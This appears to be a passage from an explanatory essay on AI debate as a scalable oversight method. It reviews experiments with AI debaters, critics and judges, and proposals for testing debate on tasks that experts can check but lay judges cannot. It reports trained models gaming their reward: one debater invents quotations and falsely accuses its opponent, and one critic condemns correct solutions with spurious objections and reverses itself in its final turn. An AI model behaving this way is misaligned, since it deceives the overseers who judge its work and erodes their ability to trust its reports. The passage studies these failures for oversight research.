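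The limit did not make Bob honest. One version of his instructions told him to confirm correct solutions, but by late in training he rarely did, because admitting that Alice was right reduced his reward. He pointed out real gaps in her reasoning but also quibbled about the wording of problems. When the researchers weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning before it answered, Bob invented quotations and falsely accused Alice of misreading the question. Letting Alice reply then restored much of the lost accuracy, although she began writing in capital letters and accusing Bob in turn.

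Another test may be more relevant to leaves that are hard to check. The researchers used the answer key to train Bob, rewarding him when he led the judge to the correct verdict, whether or not Alice was right. He improved only slowly, although he learned to say accurately whether a solution was correct when that was his only task. Even in mathematics, knowing whether a solution was correct and getting this judge to reach the right verdict were different skills.

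Each problem contained all the information needed to solve it, so the judge could in principle have checked every decisive point. The researchers warn that tasks involving "value judgments, ambiguous correctness, or outputs difficult for humans to evaluate, may behave differently." They expect a judge to find it much harder to tell a sound argument from a merely plausible one when the question has no objective answer.

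Wells and colleagues reported a less reassuring result in July 2026. They too trained debaters on mathematics with a weaker AI judge, but used easier problems that the starting model could already mostly solve. The solutions became more accurate during training, yet the judge increasingly rejected correct ones. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language, often with spurious objections. In debates with two critiques, it sometimes first agreed that a solution looked correct, then called it wrong in its last turn, when the other side could no longer answer. The critic gradually swayed even a judge that could check the decisive point and at the start told right solutions from wrong ones almost perfectly, though this took longer.

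J shows how solutions could improve while verdicts got worse. Suppose a judge first accepts 90% of right solutions and 30% of wrong ones, and the critic's attacks reduce these to 30% and 10%. The judge now rejects most right solutions, but J is still positive, at 0.2, so training continues to favour right solutions over wrong ones. A developer who only wants good solutions might tolerate this, but it would be a serious problem for one who wants people to rely on the critic's objections.

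As a cheaper substitute for training, Arcadia Alignment had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to each problem, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique, then calculated what would happen if each side submitted whichever of several attempts the judge liked best. On programming problems, selecting solutions this way without a critic made them less accurate, and adding a critic reversed the effect. Selecting the most effective critiques made no measurable further difference. The main comparison covered only 28 problems, and allowing replies lowered accuracy on one of the three kinds of task. The judge saw the full problem but had to give its verdict without reasoning first.

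By contrast, DeepMind's researchers found in preliminary runs that a critic that did not learn alongside Alice gave results no better than having no critic. The two findings may be compatible, because choosing the best of 20 solutions puts much less pressure on a fixed critic than a long training run, in which Alice has time to discover what the critic misses. Arcadia Alignment also suggests that training the critic may start to matter only under that greater pressure.

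In all of these recent experiments, the judge ruled on a whole answer, not on a leaf at the end of a recursive debate. Elasky and colleagues found that removing every reply after the critic's first statement barely changed the verdicts. Guan and Hou did train debaters to split claims into subclaims, but their models learned too little to test the idea. There is therefore little experimental evidence about the last step of a recursive debate, even when the leaf has a known answer.

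### Questions that experts can check and judges can't

Bowkis and colleagues propose two ways to test debate on tasks that are closer to fuzzy research questions but still have an answer key. One is to use tasks that are easy for a specialist to judge but hard for other people. The specialist's verdict serves as the answer key, and researchers measure how much a debate helps non-specialists reach it.

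In the vaccine debate, epidemiologists could rate fifty older sets of observational studies as strong or weak grounds for action, and lay judges would then hear debates about the same studies. Recchia and colleagues similarly had experts check the answers to their law and medical questions, but each of those questions had one definite answer. Judges in the new experiment would weigh evidence in cases where even a good judge can't point to a single decisive fact.

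This would test whether debate can transfer an expert's judgment to somebody without the expertise, but not whether the expert is right. Suppose that lay judges agree with the experts on 90% of yes-or-no questions and the experts are right on 80%. With that same 90% agreement, the lay judges could be right on anywhere from 70% of the questions, if the experts were right in every disagreement, to 90%, if the experts were wrong in every one.

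It would also miss mistakes that experts and lay judges share, such as the old belief in the luminiferous aether. It would have to leave out questions on which specialists disagree, because they have no answer key, but the city may need help with those questions. And the gap between a layperson and an epidemiologist may be a poor model of the gap between an epidemiologist and a far more capable AI system, which could rely on concepts that no person has.

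### Finished research that the model has not seen

The other proposal is to use research that finished after the model's training data ended. The researchers know the result, but the debaters have to argue about it without having read it. This resembles the forecasting experiments on questions that had since resolved, but it could also cover decisions within a project, such as which experiment to run next. Bowkis and colleagues suggest collecting the notes, code and meeting records of completed projects and testing how well AI agents continue the work from partway through. There would be more unseen projects for older models, because their training data ended earlier.

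For the one-dose claim, a developer could use vaccine trials that reported their results last month. The debaters would see only what scientists knew before each trial began, and the judge would decide whether one dose would prove as good as two. The judge could not check the decisive point during the debate because the evidence would be missing, as it is for a real forecast or an unrun experiment. Afterwards, researchers could check the verdict against the trial results. None of the experiments above keeps the decisive evidence out of the debate in this way while still letting researchers check the verdict.

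The number of suitable projects is likely to be small. With 60 projects, a measured judge accuracy of 70% would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. Researchers would also have to make sure that the projects' results had not leaked into the training data through early drafts or conference talks.

A finished project can have reached the wrong conclusion, especially if its question was fuzzy. It also shows only how the scientists' chosen plan turned out. If a debater argues that they should have run a different experiment, nobody can look up how that experiment would have ended, so a judge who prefers the better plan might still be marked wrong. Projects that finish within months are also weak evidence about research whose value appears after decades.

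Some leaf claims would remain outside both tests. Epidemiologists have no special authority over whether the poorest district should receive the first doses, and no trial will answer that question. Bowkis and colleagues point out that researchers can reliably test alignment methods only on models weaker than people, where mistakes are easier to notice and less harmful. The most dangerous technical question is whether a much stronger system would behave well when it could cause serious harm. There is no completed example to check that answer against either, because nobody can safely give such a system the chance.
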